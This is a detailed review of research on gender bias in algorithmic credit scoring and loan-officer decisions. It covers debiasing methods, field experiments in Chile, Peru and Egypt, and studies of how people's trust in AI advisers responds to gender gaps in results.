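A project in the Dominican Republic is designed to follow women after they borrow. Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019) reported that 93 per cent of women scored higher under separate models for women and men than under a shared one. Very small increases could produce that percentage, so little can be inferred from it about how many women would qualify for loans.

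J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes the trial that followed, in which 1,928 women applied for a digital loan. The researchers score each applicant with both a standard model and one trained only on women. If only one model would approve her, they decide at random whether she gets access to the loan. Six months later they compare outcomes such as work, control over assets and violence by a partner. This way they can test whether the additional loans help the women who receive them, which they could not learn from repayment records alone. J-PAL still lists the results as forthcoming.

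Mexico's banking rules also take gender into account. Since 2021, banks have reduced the estimated probability of default on women's personal loans by 4 per cent when calculating how much money to set aside against possible losses. A 10 per cent risk becomes 9.6 per cent, which makes lending to women slightly cheaper for the bank.

### Finding the input behind a gap

Lenders that are barred from using gender can look for the inputs that cause a gender gap. Hurlin and colleagues developed a way to do this without changing the existing model. Suppose the model approves fewer women than men, and the difference is statistically significant. The analyst gives every applicant the same value for one input, such as two years in the current job, and runs the model again, then repeats the test with other values and other inputs. If the gap is no longer statistically significant at any one of an input's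 values, that input helped to produce it.

The lender can then set the input to that value for everyone. If several such changes work, it chooses the one that reduces accuracy or profit least. The model does not need retraining, so the method is practical for regulators and for bank staff who check models they did not build.

Some of the inputs the researchers identified were only weakly related to gender and to default. Hiding one of them can still help if it breaks up a combination of inputs that reveals gender, such as income, industry and employment history. The researchers also found that technical settings chosen during training strongly affected whether a model passed, so two developers with the same data could get different results.

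A model that passes such a test may still treat women and men differently. The German data contained 310 women and 690 men. If a model approved about 70 per cent of applicants overall, a simple comparison of approval rates could not distinguish a gap below about six percentage points from chance. Fixing an input also discards useful information about risk. If job tenure were fixed, an applicant with 15 years in the same job would get no credit for it.

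### Changing the data, the cut-off or the model

Other remedies alter the training data. Kelley and colleagues balanced the numbers of women and men, either by removing some men's records or by adding more records for women. In the work experience example, the model would then learn that three years is enough. It would approve the women who deserve loans, but also men with three years who are more likely to default. Both versions lessened discrimination, but they also reduced accuracy and profit by varying amounts.

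Reweighing keeps every record but gives some more weight than others. The standard form makes repayment look equally common in both groups. At the hypothetical lender described earlier, 750 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men would repay. Reweighing would count each woman who repaid as 0.97 of a person and each woman who defaulted as 1.10, with the opposite adjustment for men, so that both groups appeared to repay 72.5 per cent of the time. This would hurt women by hiding their better record. The technique suits a group whose recorded outcomes are worse because of past disadvantage.

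Alcarva tested it on such a group, defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position, not gender. He also tried adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to identify an applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and the first is penalised whenever the second is correct.

| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scoring model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
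| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 0.011 lower than without it | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Both remedies raised the ratio above four-fifths but modestly reduced accuracy. The results may not apply to women, whose approval rates at the lenders described here were much closer to men's. The neural network was more accurate than the simple model but treated the disadvantaged group worse. Kelley and colleagues, however, found that machine learning discriminated less against women than traditional models did, so a lender can't assume that a more advanced model will be either fairer or less fair.

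Changing the cut-off is simpler. If a model predicts an 11 per cent risk for women whose true risk is 10 per cent, a lender with a 10 per cent limit could accept women with a predicted risk of up to 11 per cent. It would then hold both genders to the same limit on true risk. But the lender would need to know each applicant's gender, and it would approve a woman and refuse a man with the same predicted risk of 11 per cent, which is disparate treatment.

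A lender can avoid that by using gender only to choose between models. Kelley and colleagues trained models without gender but used it to select technical settings, such as how many inputs a model should have. This reduced discrimination and lowered profit slightly.

In one study, predicting each applicant's gender from other data and feeding the prediction into the lending model cut discrimination by almost 70 per cent and raised profit by 0.15 per cent. The predictions were up to 91 per cent accurate. US law probably forbids this method, however, because the prediction is a deliberate proxy for gender.

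Better data could help even if lenders don't use gender. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that new inputs might explain why women default less than lenders would predict from their files, but don't know what those inputs would be. The delivery-app data in Mexico predicted default well for people without a credit score, but the shared model was still slightly less accurate for women (0.744) than for men (0.757).

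### Should models see gender?

The argument for letting models use gender is that ignoring it can make women look riskier than they are, because men default more often. Andreeva and Matuszyk add that banning its use takes away one way for women to show that they are good risks. If models could use gender, lenders' predictions would stay as accurate or improve slightly.

Critics object, as the Finnish tribunal did in the Svea case, that a lender should judge people on their own conduct. If a model used gender, a man who has never missed a payment would pay more because other men have. But under a gender-blind model, a careful woman already pays more because men with similar credit records miss payments. The disagreement is therefore over whether gender is an acceptable basis for judging people by group averages. Someone with a low score can lengthen their credit history or pay down a debt,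 but cannot reasonably be expected to change gender.

More accurate models also don't always help the disadvantaged group. At the US online lender, the gender-blind and race-blind model underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender would have lowered their approval rate by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Anyone who wants models to use gender because it makes prices more accurate has to explain why the same reasoning should not apply to race. One could defend a rule that allows only changes that help disadvantaged groups, but on grounds of fairness rather than accuracy. Adding gender alone could also raise women's prices at a lender whose existing model underestimates their risk.

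Records from a lender that once accepted only the safest women may also make women look safer than they are. A lender that used gender in its predictions would have to keep checking them against new loans as it approved more women.

These objections are much weaker when lenders collect gender only to test a model, which Kelley and colleagues think the law should at least allow. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Reducing Bias in Algorithmic Decisions Cannot Rely on Blind Approaches* attributes the US ban on collection to fears that lenders would misuse the data. A lender could reduce that risk by keeping the data from the staff and software that decide applications, while letting auditors compare women's predicted and actual defaults.

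## Experiments comparing loan officers with algorithms

An algorithm that treats women worse than men may still be fairer than the loan officers it replaces. In experiments in Chile and Egypt, officers approved men more readily than women. At a Peruvian bank, women near the approval threshold borrowed less often than men when officers decided, but about as often when the bank approved them automatically. Giving officers an algorithm's advice is a less reliable way to reduce disparities than automating the decision, because officers can follow the advice more readily for one gender than the other.

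### What random assignment adds to loan records

Loan records can fail to show discrimination by loan officers. In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) examined the Chilean banking regulator's records of loan requests from 2013 to 2016 and found almost no gender gap in approvals after controlling for age, income, debts, credit score and other characteristics. They then ran an experiment in the same market and found a large gap.

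The researchers recruited 404 women and men aged 25 to 35 whose incomes, education, jobs and credit histories were similar on average. Each participant had to email four loan requests, for between $1,500 and $13,500, to assigned loan officers. The researchers chose the amounts and the officers at random, supplied the wording and forbade negotiation. The applicants had to be real people because banks check identities with credit bureaus. Since the researchers couldn't assign gender at random, the result depends on how comparable the women and men were.

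The participants sent about 1,300 requests. Officers replied to women as often as to men. They approved about 35 per cent of men's requests, but the approval rate for women was 6.4 percentage points, or 18 per cent, lower.

This may not have shown up in the regulator's records because they don't include which officer handled a request or everything the officer knew. For example, if women applied only when confident of repaying, they might be safer borrowers than their files suggested. Discrimination could cancel out this advantage and leave approval rates equal. Random assignment prevents women and men from systematically choosing different loans or officers.

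Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed the officers about whether they preferred male or female clients. Officers who preferred men approved women 54 per cent less often than men, while the others did not discriminate. The researchers also told half the officers that women repay more reliably. In the published version, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) report that this information changed biased officers' beliefs but not how much they discriminated. This suggests that they preferred lending to men for reasons other than risk. An accurate model might treat women better than these officers did, but the experiment did not test one.

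Officers may also discriminate in the terms they offer, which approval rates don't measure. Brock and de Haas, in *Discriminatory Lending*, gave 334 Turkish loan officers real small-business applications with the applicant's gender randomly changed. The officers approved women and men equally often, but were 26 per cent more likely to require a guarantor for a woman.

### Automatic approval in Peru

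*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studied a large Peruvian bank that tried a new way of screening small businesses in 2012 and 2013. Owners answered questions about their personality, intelligence and integrity on a tablet, and received a score. The bank automatically offered a loan to anyone who scored above a threshold and based the amount on the score. If an owner scored below the threshold, a loan officer visited the business, considered the owner's credit score and decided whether to lend. Officers also had more freedom to set the amount.

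The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above the threshold with people just below it. Comparing everyone above with everyone below would mix the effect of automation with other differences between high and low scorers. Owners close to the threshold are probably much alike, except that only those below it need an officer's approval. If borrowing jumps at the threshold while the owners' other characteristics don't, automatic approval is the likely cause. The researchers found no sign that applicants had manipulated their scores to get above the threshold.

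The bank received 1,883 applications, about half of them from women. These are the results near the threshold, before adjusting for differences such as age and sales:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Below: bank offered a loan | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| Below: took out a new loan from any lender | 28.4% | 47.7% |
| Above: bank offered a loan | 100% | 100% |
| Above: took out a new loan from any lender | 54.8% | 54.0% |

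The figures for offers cover 598 applicants, and the figures for new loans within six months cover 279 who scored closer to the threshold. The small difference in offers below the threshold could easily be due to chance. The 19-point gap in borrowing is much harder to attribute to chance, and adjusting for the owners' characteristics reduced it only to 18 points.

Automatic approval raised the share of women with a new loan by about 26 percentage points and the share of men with one by only 6 points, though the increase for men could be due to chance. The estimated effect on the gender gap is about 20 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −3 to 43 points, so automation may have narrowed the gap by much less.

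The evidence on loan size is weaker. Among 187 people who borrowed, women below the threshold received loans about 45 per cent smaller than comparable men. The published figure of 61 per cent is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale misread as a percentage. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Above the threshold, women's loans were about 19 per cent smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are too imprecise to show that automation narrowed the gap in loan size.

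Arraiz and colleagues believe that officers offered women smaller loans, which more women then declined. This is plausible, but the researchers saw only the size of loans that people took out, many of them from other lenders. For the bank's own loans, they had 60 loan amounts near the threshold, too few to detect a clear gender gap.

Women's repayment doesn't explain why they borrowed less. Two years after applying, 5.5 per cent of women and 12.2 per cent of men just below the threshold had overdue debt. Above it, the shares were 1.4 and 6.7 per cent. Women below the threshold had fewer loans to fall behind on, but women above it borrowed as often as men and were still less likely to have overdue debt.

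The bank's rule made offers equal above the threshold. The algorithm could still have disadvantaged women if fewer of them had scored high enough, but women's and men's scores had similar distributions.

### Replacing staff who favour women

*Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study of the Asian micro-lender described earlier, confirms that the lender's employees favoured women. In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues estimated how the employees made decisions and trained an algorithm on the loans the employees had approved. They tested both on applicants from the month when the lender approved everyone. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher the approval rate would be for creditworthy women than for creditworthy men.

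| | Employees | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| First-time applicants | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Repeat applicants | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The algorithm reduced the gender gap and would have raised expected profit by about 11 per cent. The gap in the employees' decisions was smaller for repeat applicants, whose past repayments gave the employees a better basis for judgement than gender.

In a simulation, removing the employees' biased preferences and beliefs cut their overall gap to 2.5 points. An algorithm trained on the loans these unbiased employees would have approved had a gap of 5.6 points. Correcting staff bias, if a lender can do it, may therefore make treatment more equal than replacing staff with an algorithm would. In Chile, however, giving officers accurate information did not reduce discrimination.

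Some of the algorithm's remaining gap may not be bias, because women at this lender repaid more reliably than men. Even with the same risk limit for both, the algorithm could approve a larger share of creditworthy women.

### Generosity towards men in Egypt

In *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, Jung (2025) asked 720 loan officers from 29 Egyptian microfinance institutions to judge past small-business loans from a set of 50, of which 60 per cent had been repaid and the rest had ended in default. Each officer judged ten loans in the first round. Jung showed each application with a man's name to some officers and a woman's name to others. Officers earned more for correct decisions than for mistakes.

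The loan officers approved 75.2 per cent of applications with a man's name and 70.8 per cent of the same applications with a woman's name, a relative difference of 6.2 per cent. Among loans that had defaulted, they approved about 76 per cent under male names and 66 per cent under female names. Among loans that had been repaid, the gap was about 1 point and could be due to chance. The overall gap came mostly from officers approving loans to unreliable men that they would have refused to similar women.

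Creditworthy women lost little from this bias, but the lender would bear the cost of the extra bad loans to men. An equal opportunity test would barely detect the bias because it covers only applicants who would repay. An equalised odds test would reveal it because it also covers those who would default.

Jung found the same pattern among applicants with past late payments or low credit scores. When a machine-learning model sorted the loans by predicted repayment, the gender gap was 6.8 points among the weaker loans and 3.1 points among the stronger ones, but this difference could be due to chance. All 50 loans had passed a lender's original screening, so the experiment excluded the worst applications.

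Jung also tested two ways to reduce the bias. Some officers received feedback from an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link men with careers and women with family. Others received double the usual bonuses and penalties, and a third group received both treatments. Doubling the bonuses and penalties reduced the gender gap by 6.6 points and the combination by 4.8 points, both enough to eliminate the original 4.4-point gap. The doubled incentives made officers more accurate about men's applications but had no clear effect on their accuracy about women's, as one would expect if they had been too lenient with men.

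Feedback alone had no statistically significant effect. But the estimated reduction was 2.6 points among officers whose test results showed at least a moderate association of men with careers, and 4.0 points among the others. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

### When officers can override AI

In the second round, Jung gave some officers advice from an AI chatbot on ten new applications. Jung had fixed the recommendations in advance, so they did not change with the applicant's name. Eight were correct, and the other two were to approve loans that had defaulted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, gave two reasons for each recommendation. One group of officers could only read the advice, while another could also ask the chatbot questions.

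Officers without AI made the right decision about 55 per cent of the time. Those who could only read the AI's advice were right 64 per cent of the time, and those who could also ask questions were right 62 per cent of the time. Officers would have been right 80 per cent of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so they often overruled good advice.

Being able to question the chatbot also made officers favour men more when it wrongly recommended approval. Officers' rate of following these recommendations for male names, minus their rate for female names, was 11.3 points higher in the group that could ask questions than in the group that could only read. Jung found no such difference for correct recommendations. Officers also asked more questions and expressed more disagreement when the chatbot wrongly recommended approving a woman. Each officer saw only two wrong recommendations,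 so these results are based on far fewer decisions than the first-round gap.

A bank that tested only the chatbot's recommendations would have found no gender gap. To detect this problem, it would have to compare the advice with the officers' final decisions.

The chatbot was also more accurate than GPT-4o, the model behind it, which got only 48 per cent right when Jung asked it to predict the outcomes of the 50 loans. The experiment therefore tested how officers might use a good adviser. Their decisions affected no real customers.

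Removing gender from a model may not prevent officers from treating women worse. Suppose women with a certain credit file have an 8 per cent risk of default and men with the same file 12 per cent, but a gender-blind model predicts 10 per cent for both. An officer who wrongly believes that women are riskier may raise the estimate for women above 10 per cent, making it less accurate. The officer would have less reason to adjust the estimate if the model already took gender into account.

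*1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which employees worked with a machine-learning model. Employees who had both extensive information about applicants and explanations of the model's predictions reduced defaults compared with the model alone. Having both led them to reconsider their decisions, which also narrowed gender gaps.

### Why results differ between lenders

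An algorithm may remove less gender bias when it replaces experienced loan officers. The Peruvian bank had only a small share of the small-business loan market, so its officers probably had less experience with these borrowers than officers at lenders with a larger share. Before the pilot, applicants had borrowed from various lenders, and women near the threshold had done so about as often as men. In Egypt, the gender gap was 7.3 points among less experienced officers and 1.8 points among more experienced ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

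The quality of the applicants can also affect how much discrimination an experiment finds. In *Discrimination and Access to Capital*, Ayalew, Manian and Sheth (2023) had 84 Ethiopian loan officers judge entries in a business-plan competition, with the business owner's gender randomly assigned. They concluded that discrimination by lenders was unlikely to be a key reason for women's lower access to finance. Jung suggests that the entrants may have been too strong, and the officers too experienced, for bias to appear. If officers favour men mainly among weak applicants, an experiment with strong applicants will find little discrimination.

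Competition between banks may also limit discrimination. In Chile, officers who preferred male clients discriminated more in areas where a few banks dominated the market. Becker's theory of discrimination predicts this, because profitable female customers whom a bank turns away are more likely to go to a rival if the bank has many competitors.

The Peruvian results are most relevant to lenders that let an algorithm make the final decision. The Egyptian experiment is a closer comparison for banks whose staff make that decision with a model's help.

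## An experiment that showed people a bank adviser's results by gender

Few customers see a bank's results broken down by gender, so researchers studying how people would react have to invent them. Draws and colleagues did this in June 2019 with a fictional robo-adviser, in the most direct test of group-level disclosure in banking. They concluded that a gender gap reduces trust, and that men lost as much trust as women even though the gap favoured men. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, though it comes mainly from the largest gap they tested, and the evidence for the second is weaker.

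### The two steps

Participants imagined that their bank offered an "AI advisor" in its app, which would monitor their finances and suggest ways to save or invest. In the first step, everyone read that users' bank balances grew by an average of 20 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for customers who didn't use the adviser. They then responded to three statements:

- "In general, the AI advisor can be trusted to make correct recommendations" (seven-point scale, from strongly disagree to strongly agree)
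- "I would personally use the AI Advisor" (yes or no)
- "I would personally benefit from using the AI advisor" (the same seven-point scale)

In the second step, participants saw the table again with extra rows for men and women, and responded to the same statements. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of this table. In every version, users as a whole still gained 20 per cent, and male and female non-users each gained 10 per cent.

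| Version | Men using the adviser | Women using the adviser | Women using it, compared with women not using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% | 10 points better |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 5 points better |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | No difference |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 5 points worse |

The researchers analysed how much each person's answers changed between the two steps. Some people distrust automated advice from the start, and comparing only final answers would mix that distrust with their reaction to the gap.

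They recruited 554 people through Figure Eight, an online platform for small paid tasks, and 13 through direct contacts. They excluded 73 people for writing almost nothing in a required text field, finishing in under a minute or taking more than ten minutes. They also excluded five who did not identify as male or female. This left 238 men and 251 women, with an average age of 42.

### Trust and willingness to use the adviser

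The change in trust differed between the four versions by more than chance would explain (p < 0.001), but the effect was modest. The reported test statistic implies that the version people saw accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how much their trust changed.

When the researchers compared the versions in pairs, only the version with extreme bias differed reliably from the one with equal results. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the extreme gap would have lost more trust about 62 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, by a calculation from the published figures. If the gap had no effect, this would be 50 per cent. Average trust tended to fall as the gap widened, but the experiment could not establish whether a gap of 10 or 20 points lowers trust.

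Willingness to use the adviser followed a different pattern:

| Version | Switched from "yes" to "no" | Switched from "no" to "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 of 124 (0.8%) | 2 |
| Little bias | 9 of 121 (7.4%) | 1 |
| Strong bias | 23 of 121 (19.0%) | 1 |
| Extreme bias | 16 of 122 (13.1%) | 1 |

These groups add up to 488 people, one fewer than the 489 in the sample.

Draws and colleagues say the share of people who gave up on the adviser increased with the bias, but it was lower under extreme bias than under strong bias. That drop could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2). The true reaction might keep growing with the gap, level off or weaken. The researchers' test showed that the versions differed (p < 0.001), but not that the share rose steadily with the bias.

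Strong and extreme bias clearly put more people off than equal results did. The evidence that little bias also did so is borderline, because an exact test of 9 switches against 1 gives a p-value of about 0.009, just above the 0.008 limit the researchers used when comparing trust between pairs of versions.

Under strong bias, almost a fifth of participants stopped wanting the adviser, although trust had not fallen reliably. Self-interest could explain this, because women in that version would gain 10 per cent with or without the adviser. A woman might still believe that its recommendations were generally correct but see no reason to use it. The published counts do not separate women from men, so they don't show whether any men turned away from an adviser that favoured them. Women could have made all 23 switches, in which case about 37 per cent of the women in that version changed their minds.

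The percentages also understate the share of people who changed their minds among those who could, because anyone who answered "no" in the first step could not switch to it in the second. The paper doesn't report how many people answered "no" in the first step. If 80 per cent of the strong-bias group had initially said "yes", the 23 people who switched would be 24 per cent of those who could.

### Disclosure compared with silence

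The experiment can't show how customers react to results by gender compared with hearing nothing, which a bank would want to know before deciding whether to publish them. Everyone saw a table by gender in the second step, showing either a gap or equal results. If some people suspect a gap until they learn otherwise, equal results would reassure them, and the difference between the two versions would include that reassurance as well as the harm from disclosing a gap.

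*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) did include people who were told nothing about how an algorithm treated different groups. Its 1,193 US participants read about an algorithm that recommended either which job applicants to interview or which defendants to release on bail. Some read only that, while others also learned that, among similar people, the algorithm favoured historically privileged groups, favoured historically marginalised groups, or treated all groups equally. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much they trusted it to make good-quality recommendations. The table shows how each description changed average trust compared with no information about groups.

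| What participants learned | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Favours privileged groups | −1.24 | −0.92 |
| Favours marginalised groups | −0.23 (could be chance) | −0.59 |
| Treats groups equally | +0.44 (could be chance) | +0.88 |

Learning that an algorithm favoured privileged groups clearly reduced trust, even compared with no disclosure. A study that used equal treatment as its baseline, as Draws and colleagues used equal results, would have found larger losses of 1.68 points in hiring and 1.80 in bail. Those figures overstate the loss compared with no disclosure, by about a third in hiring and by nearly double in bail.

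If bank customers react similarly, disclosing a gap reduces trust less than the robo-adviser experiment suggests, and a bank with equal results might gain trust by publishing them. The comparison is rough because the two studies disclosed different things. Lima and colleagues told participants outright that the algorithm favoured some people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records, which is closer to disparate treatment. In the robo-adviser experiment, the customers might have differed in ways that explained part of the gap.

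### A gender gap or bad advice

Extreme bias was the only version that reliably lowered trust, and the only one in which women did worse with the adviser than without it. Participants may have reacted to the 30-point gap between men and women, or to the adviser leaving half its users worse off. A version in which men gained 45 per cent and women 15 per cent would have helped to separate these explanations, because it would have kept the same gap while leaving both genders better off than non-users.

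The wording of the trust question makes the second explanation more plausible. The question was whether the adviser makes correct recommendations, so a participant who did not care about equality could still have given a lower rating after learning that women lost out by using it. The average gain was always 20 per cent, but someone might reasonably take "in general" in the question to mean "for most customers".

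Draws and colleagues suggest that trust depends partly on fairness, but they did not ask participants how fair the adviser was, so they could not check whether those who lost trust were the ones who thought it unfair. Lima and colleagues asked about both trust and fairness, and participants gave lower ratings on both to algorithms that favoured privileged groups. This fits the idea but doesn't establish that one caused the other.

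The experiment's single question about recommendations also left out other kinds of trust that matter to a bank. It did not measure whether customers thought less of the adviser but more of the bank for being open about its results, or whether they would move their savings elsewhere.

Participants received no explanation for the gap. Women's balances might have grown more slowly because the adviser gave them worse recommendations, or because they asked for safer investments. A real bank would probably explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether customers would be more likely to accept the explanation or treat it as an excuse.

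### Did men lose as much trust as women?

The researchers had predicted that the gap would affect men's and women's trust differently, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.096, above both the conventional limit of 0.05 and the stricter 0.007 that the researchers adopted because they were testing several hypotheses. The gap did have different effects on how much men and women expected to benefit personally (p < 0.001). Women expected to benefit less as the gap widened, while men's expectations stayed about the same.

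This result alone can't establish that men and women reacted equally, because an experiment can miss a real difference. Draws and colleagues therefore added a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence of no difference. It compares how well statistical models predict the data. The table shows how many times better each model predicted the data than one in which neither the version nor the participant's gender affected the change in trust.

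| What affects the change in trust | Support compared with neither |
|---|---|
| Gender only | 5.4 |
| Version only | 70 |
| Version and gender, with each version affecting men and women alike | 896 |
| Version and gender, with versions affecting men and women differently | 246 |

The data are about 3.6 times as likely (896 divided by 246) under the model in which the versions affected men and women alike as under the model in which the effects differed by gender. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of about 78 per cent and the second about 22 per cent. This is moderate evidence that the gap had the same effect on both genders, but it leaves a substantial chance that it did not.

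The analysis also favours an overall difference between men and women. The data supported a model with both version and gender nearly 13 times as strongly as a model with version alone (896 divided by 70). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both genders experienced the same decrease in trust.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose men's trust falls by 0.1 points in the equal version and 0.6 in the extreme one, while women's falls by 0.3 and 0.8. Both genders' trust falls 0.5 points further in the extreme version, so the gap in the adviser's results affects them equally. Women's trust still falls 0.2 points more than men's in each version. The Bayesian analysis supports this kind of pattern, but the figures and the choice of women as the group that loses more trust are made up.

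The experiment was also too small to detect anything but a large difference between men and women in how the gap affected their trust. Only about 60 men and 60 women saw each version. If the extreme gap reduced men's trust half as much as women's, and the average effect was about as large as the one observed, a direct comparison of men and women in the equal and extreme versions would detect the difference only about one time in five at the conventional 5 per cent level. It would detect it less often at the researchers' stricter limit.

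It is also unclear how many men noticed that the gap favoured them. In the extreme version, male users gained 35 per cent instead of the 20 per cent that participants had seen for all users, but men did not on average expect to benefit more. Their answers show only that they didn't feel worse off, though Draws and colleagues interpret them as showing that men recognised their advantage. Some men may have noticed the advantage but already been near the top of the scale, or doubted that the average would apply to them. If many overlooked it, their loss of trust is weak evidence of how people react when they know a disparity benefits them.

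The researchers suggest that men may have lost trust because they cared about women in their own lives or felt loyalty towards the disadvantaged group. They propose a version of the experiment in which the people who benefit are chosen at random, which would remove any loyalty based on gender. Self-interest is another possible explanation, since a man might reason that an adviser that serves women badly has faults that could later harm him too.

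Later studies give mixed support to the idea that advantaged people lose as much trust as disadvantaged people. Lima and colleagues found that White participants and others did not differ reliably in how they rated algorithms that favoured privileged groups. About 82 per cent of participants named racial minorities as marginalised, so many White participants probably assumed that such an algorithm would favour people like them. Responses to the different algorithms did not differ reliably by gender either, but this is a weaker test because only 23 per cent of participants mentioned women or men as a marginalised group, so most may not have had gender in mind.

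Three experiments with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, provide contrary evidence. In *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, Petzel and Sowerby (2025) showed people answers with or without racial or gender disparities in salary. Women and Black Americans found the chatbot more trustworthy after seeing unbiased answers, which accounted for their greater intention to use it. Men, however, intended to use it when its answers matched their own implicit gender biases, and White Americans showed a similar pattern for race.

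If the same holds for a bank's adviser, a gap might put some men off and attract others, and an average for all men would not show this. The finding may not carry over, because a biased answer from a chatbot is a different kind of information from a table of customers' returns. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), women chose the fairer model more often than men, who tended to put performance first.

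The robo-adviser experiment tested only bias in favour of men, so it can't show how women respond to an advantage. Swapping the figures for men and women might not simply reverse the results, because people may judge an advantage for women with past discrimination in mind. In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, participants trusted an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about 1 point more than one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail study, the difference was only 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

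### Imaginary savings and small payments

Participants had no money at risk, so a man lost nothing by saying "no" to an adviser that gained men 35 per cent a year. A real customer might have to find another adviser, move their savings and perhaps accept lower returns, so they might stay with an adviser they would have rejected in the experiment. But real customers might also react more strongly, because the money would be their own.

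The platform's workers earned $0.10 each for a task that took one to ten minutes, or $0.60 to $6 an hour. Such low pay encourages people to rush. The exclusions removed the most obvious cases, but someone can spend two minutes on a task and still barely read the table. Careless answers make real differences harder to detect, including any between men and women.

Asking the same questions twice may have had the opposite effect. Participants who saw a new table with an obvious gap and then answered the same questions again could guess that the researchers expected them to change their minds. This was much harder to guess from equal figures. Some of the loss of trust may therefore reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted.

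The experiment was also run five months before the Apple Card complaints and more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. People now have far more experience of AI advice and have heard more about biased algorithms, so they might be less shocked by a gender gap, or see it as confirming what they already suspect.

The Think Forward Initiative, a partnership that included ING Bank and IBM, funded the research, and five of the six authors listed IBM affiliations. The researchers reported that their main prediction about gender failed, which is some reassurance that they did not select results to suit their expectations.

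There appears to be no direct replication. In *Trust in Fair Algorithms*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues describe a pilot in which 103 people predicted whether strangers had jobs and could earn a bonus for accurate answers. Participants had help from a model that was either fair (equally accurate for both genders) or unfair (more accurate for men). They relied slightly more on the fair model at first, but slightly more on the unfair one after learning each stranger's gender. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

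## Experiments in which people act on group differences

The people who saw the robo-adviser's results by gender only said whether they would use it. Other researchers have recorded choices: which of two investments people pick, whether they keep applying to a lender, or how much money they take away from a banker. In these experiments, people mostly acted on a gap between groups when it changed what they would receive. They also acted on gaps that affected only other people, but less strongly, and most clearly when they gave up nothing by doing so.

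### A fair investment or a more profitable one

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba and colleagues showed 1,326 US adults the past returns of two investment models and asked which they would invest in. One model paid women and men the same, while the other paid one gender more but had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50 per cent to everyone, while the biased one returned 40 per cent to men and 80 per cent to women, an average of 60 per cent. Each person made 48 such choices, and the bias favoured women in half and men in the rest.

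Some participants invested for themselves, and others invested for a client whose gender they did not know. The table shows how often participants chose the fair model.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| For themselves, when the bias favoured their gender | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| For themselves, when the bias was against their gender | 49.6% | 68.5% |
| For a client, when the bias favoured the participant's gender | 35.0% | 41.6% |
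| For a client, when the bias was against the participant's gender | 41.7% | 58.4% |

When the bias favoured a person's gender, the biased model always paid them more, so someone who cared only about money would never choose the fair model. Men still chose the fair model in about one in six of these cases, and women in about one in four. Some of these choices may have been careless, since someone answering at random would pick the fair model half the time, but everyone in the sample had passed six attention checks.

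When the bias was against participants' own gender, the fair model often also paid them more. In the example above, a man earns 50 per cent from the fair model and 40 per cent from the biased one. These participants tended to choose the fair model at least half the time once it paid their own gender as much as the biased model did. When the bias favoured participants' own gender, no gap was large enough to make them choose the fair model that often.

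Women and men also differed when their own money was not at issue. In some trials, participants' own gender earned the same from both models, while the other gender earned more from the biased one. Men chose the biased model in 69.3 per cent of these trials and women in 41.4 per cent.

In written explanations of some of their choices, women more often calculated the difference between the two genders' returns, while men paid more attention to the highest return. People who did better on a short test of quantitative reasoning chose the fair model less often, so misunderstanding the figures probably doesn't fully explain why some people preferred the biased model.

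In a follow-up experiment with 410 people, participants chose the fair model more often when the biased model had a larger gap between genders. The fair model always returned 50 per cent. When the biased model returned 55 per cent to one gender and 65 per cent to the other, so that the fair model would have left both worse off, participants chose the fair model 25.7 per cent of the time. When the biased model returned 35 and 85 per cent, they chose the fair model 58 per cent of the time.

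When investing for themselves, men chose the model biased in their favour more than four times out of five. This is compatible with the robo-adviser experiment, in which men seemed to lose trust in an adviser that favoured them, because a man can trust an adviser less and still choose it for the money.

### Investing for somebody else

The biased model has a higher average return, so choosing the fair model for a client of unknown gender lowers the client's expected profit.

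Participants were less influenced by their own gender when they invested for a client. When the bias favoured their gender, they chose the fair model in 38.3 per cent of cases, up from 21.7 per cent when investing for themselves. When it was against their gender, the share fell from 59.0 to 50.1 per cent. Participants' own returns can't explain the remaining difference. Participants may have pictured the client as someone like themselves, or felt some loyalty to their own gender.

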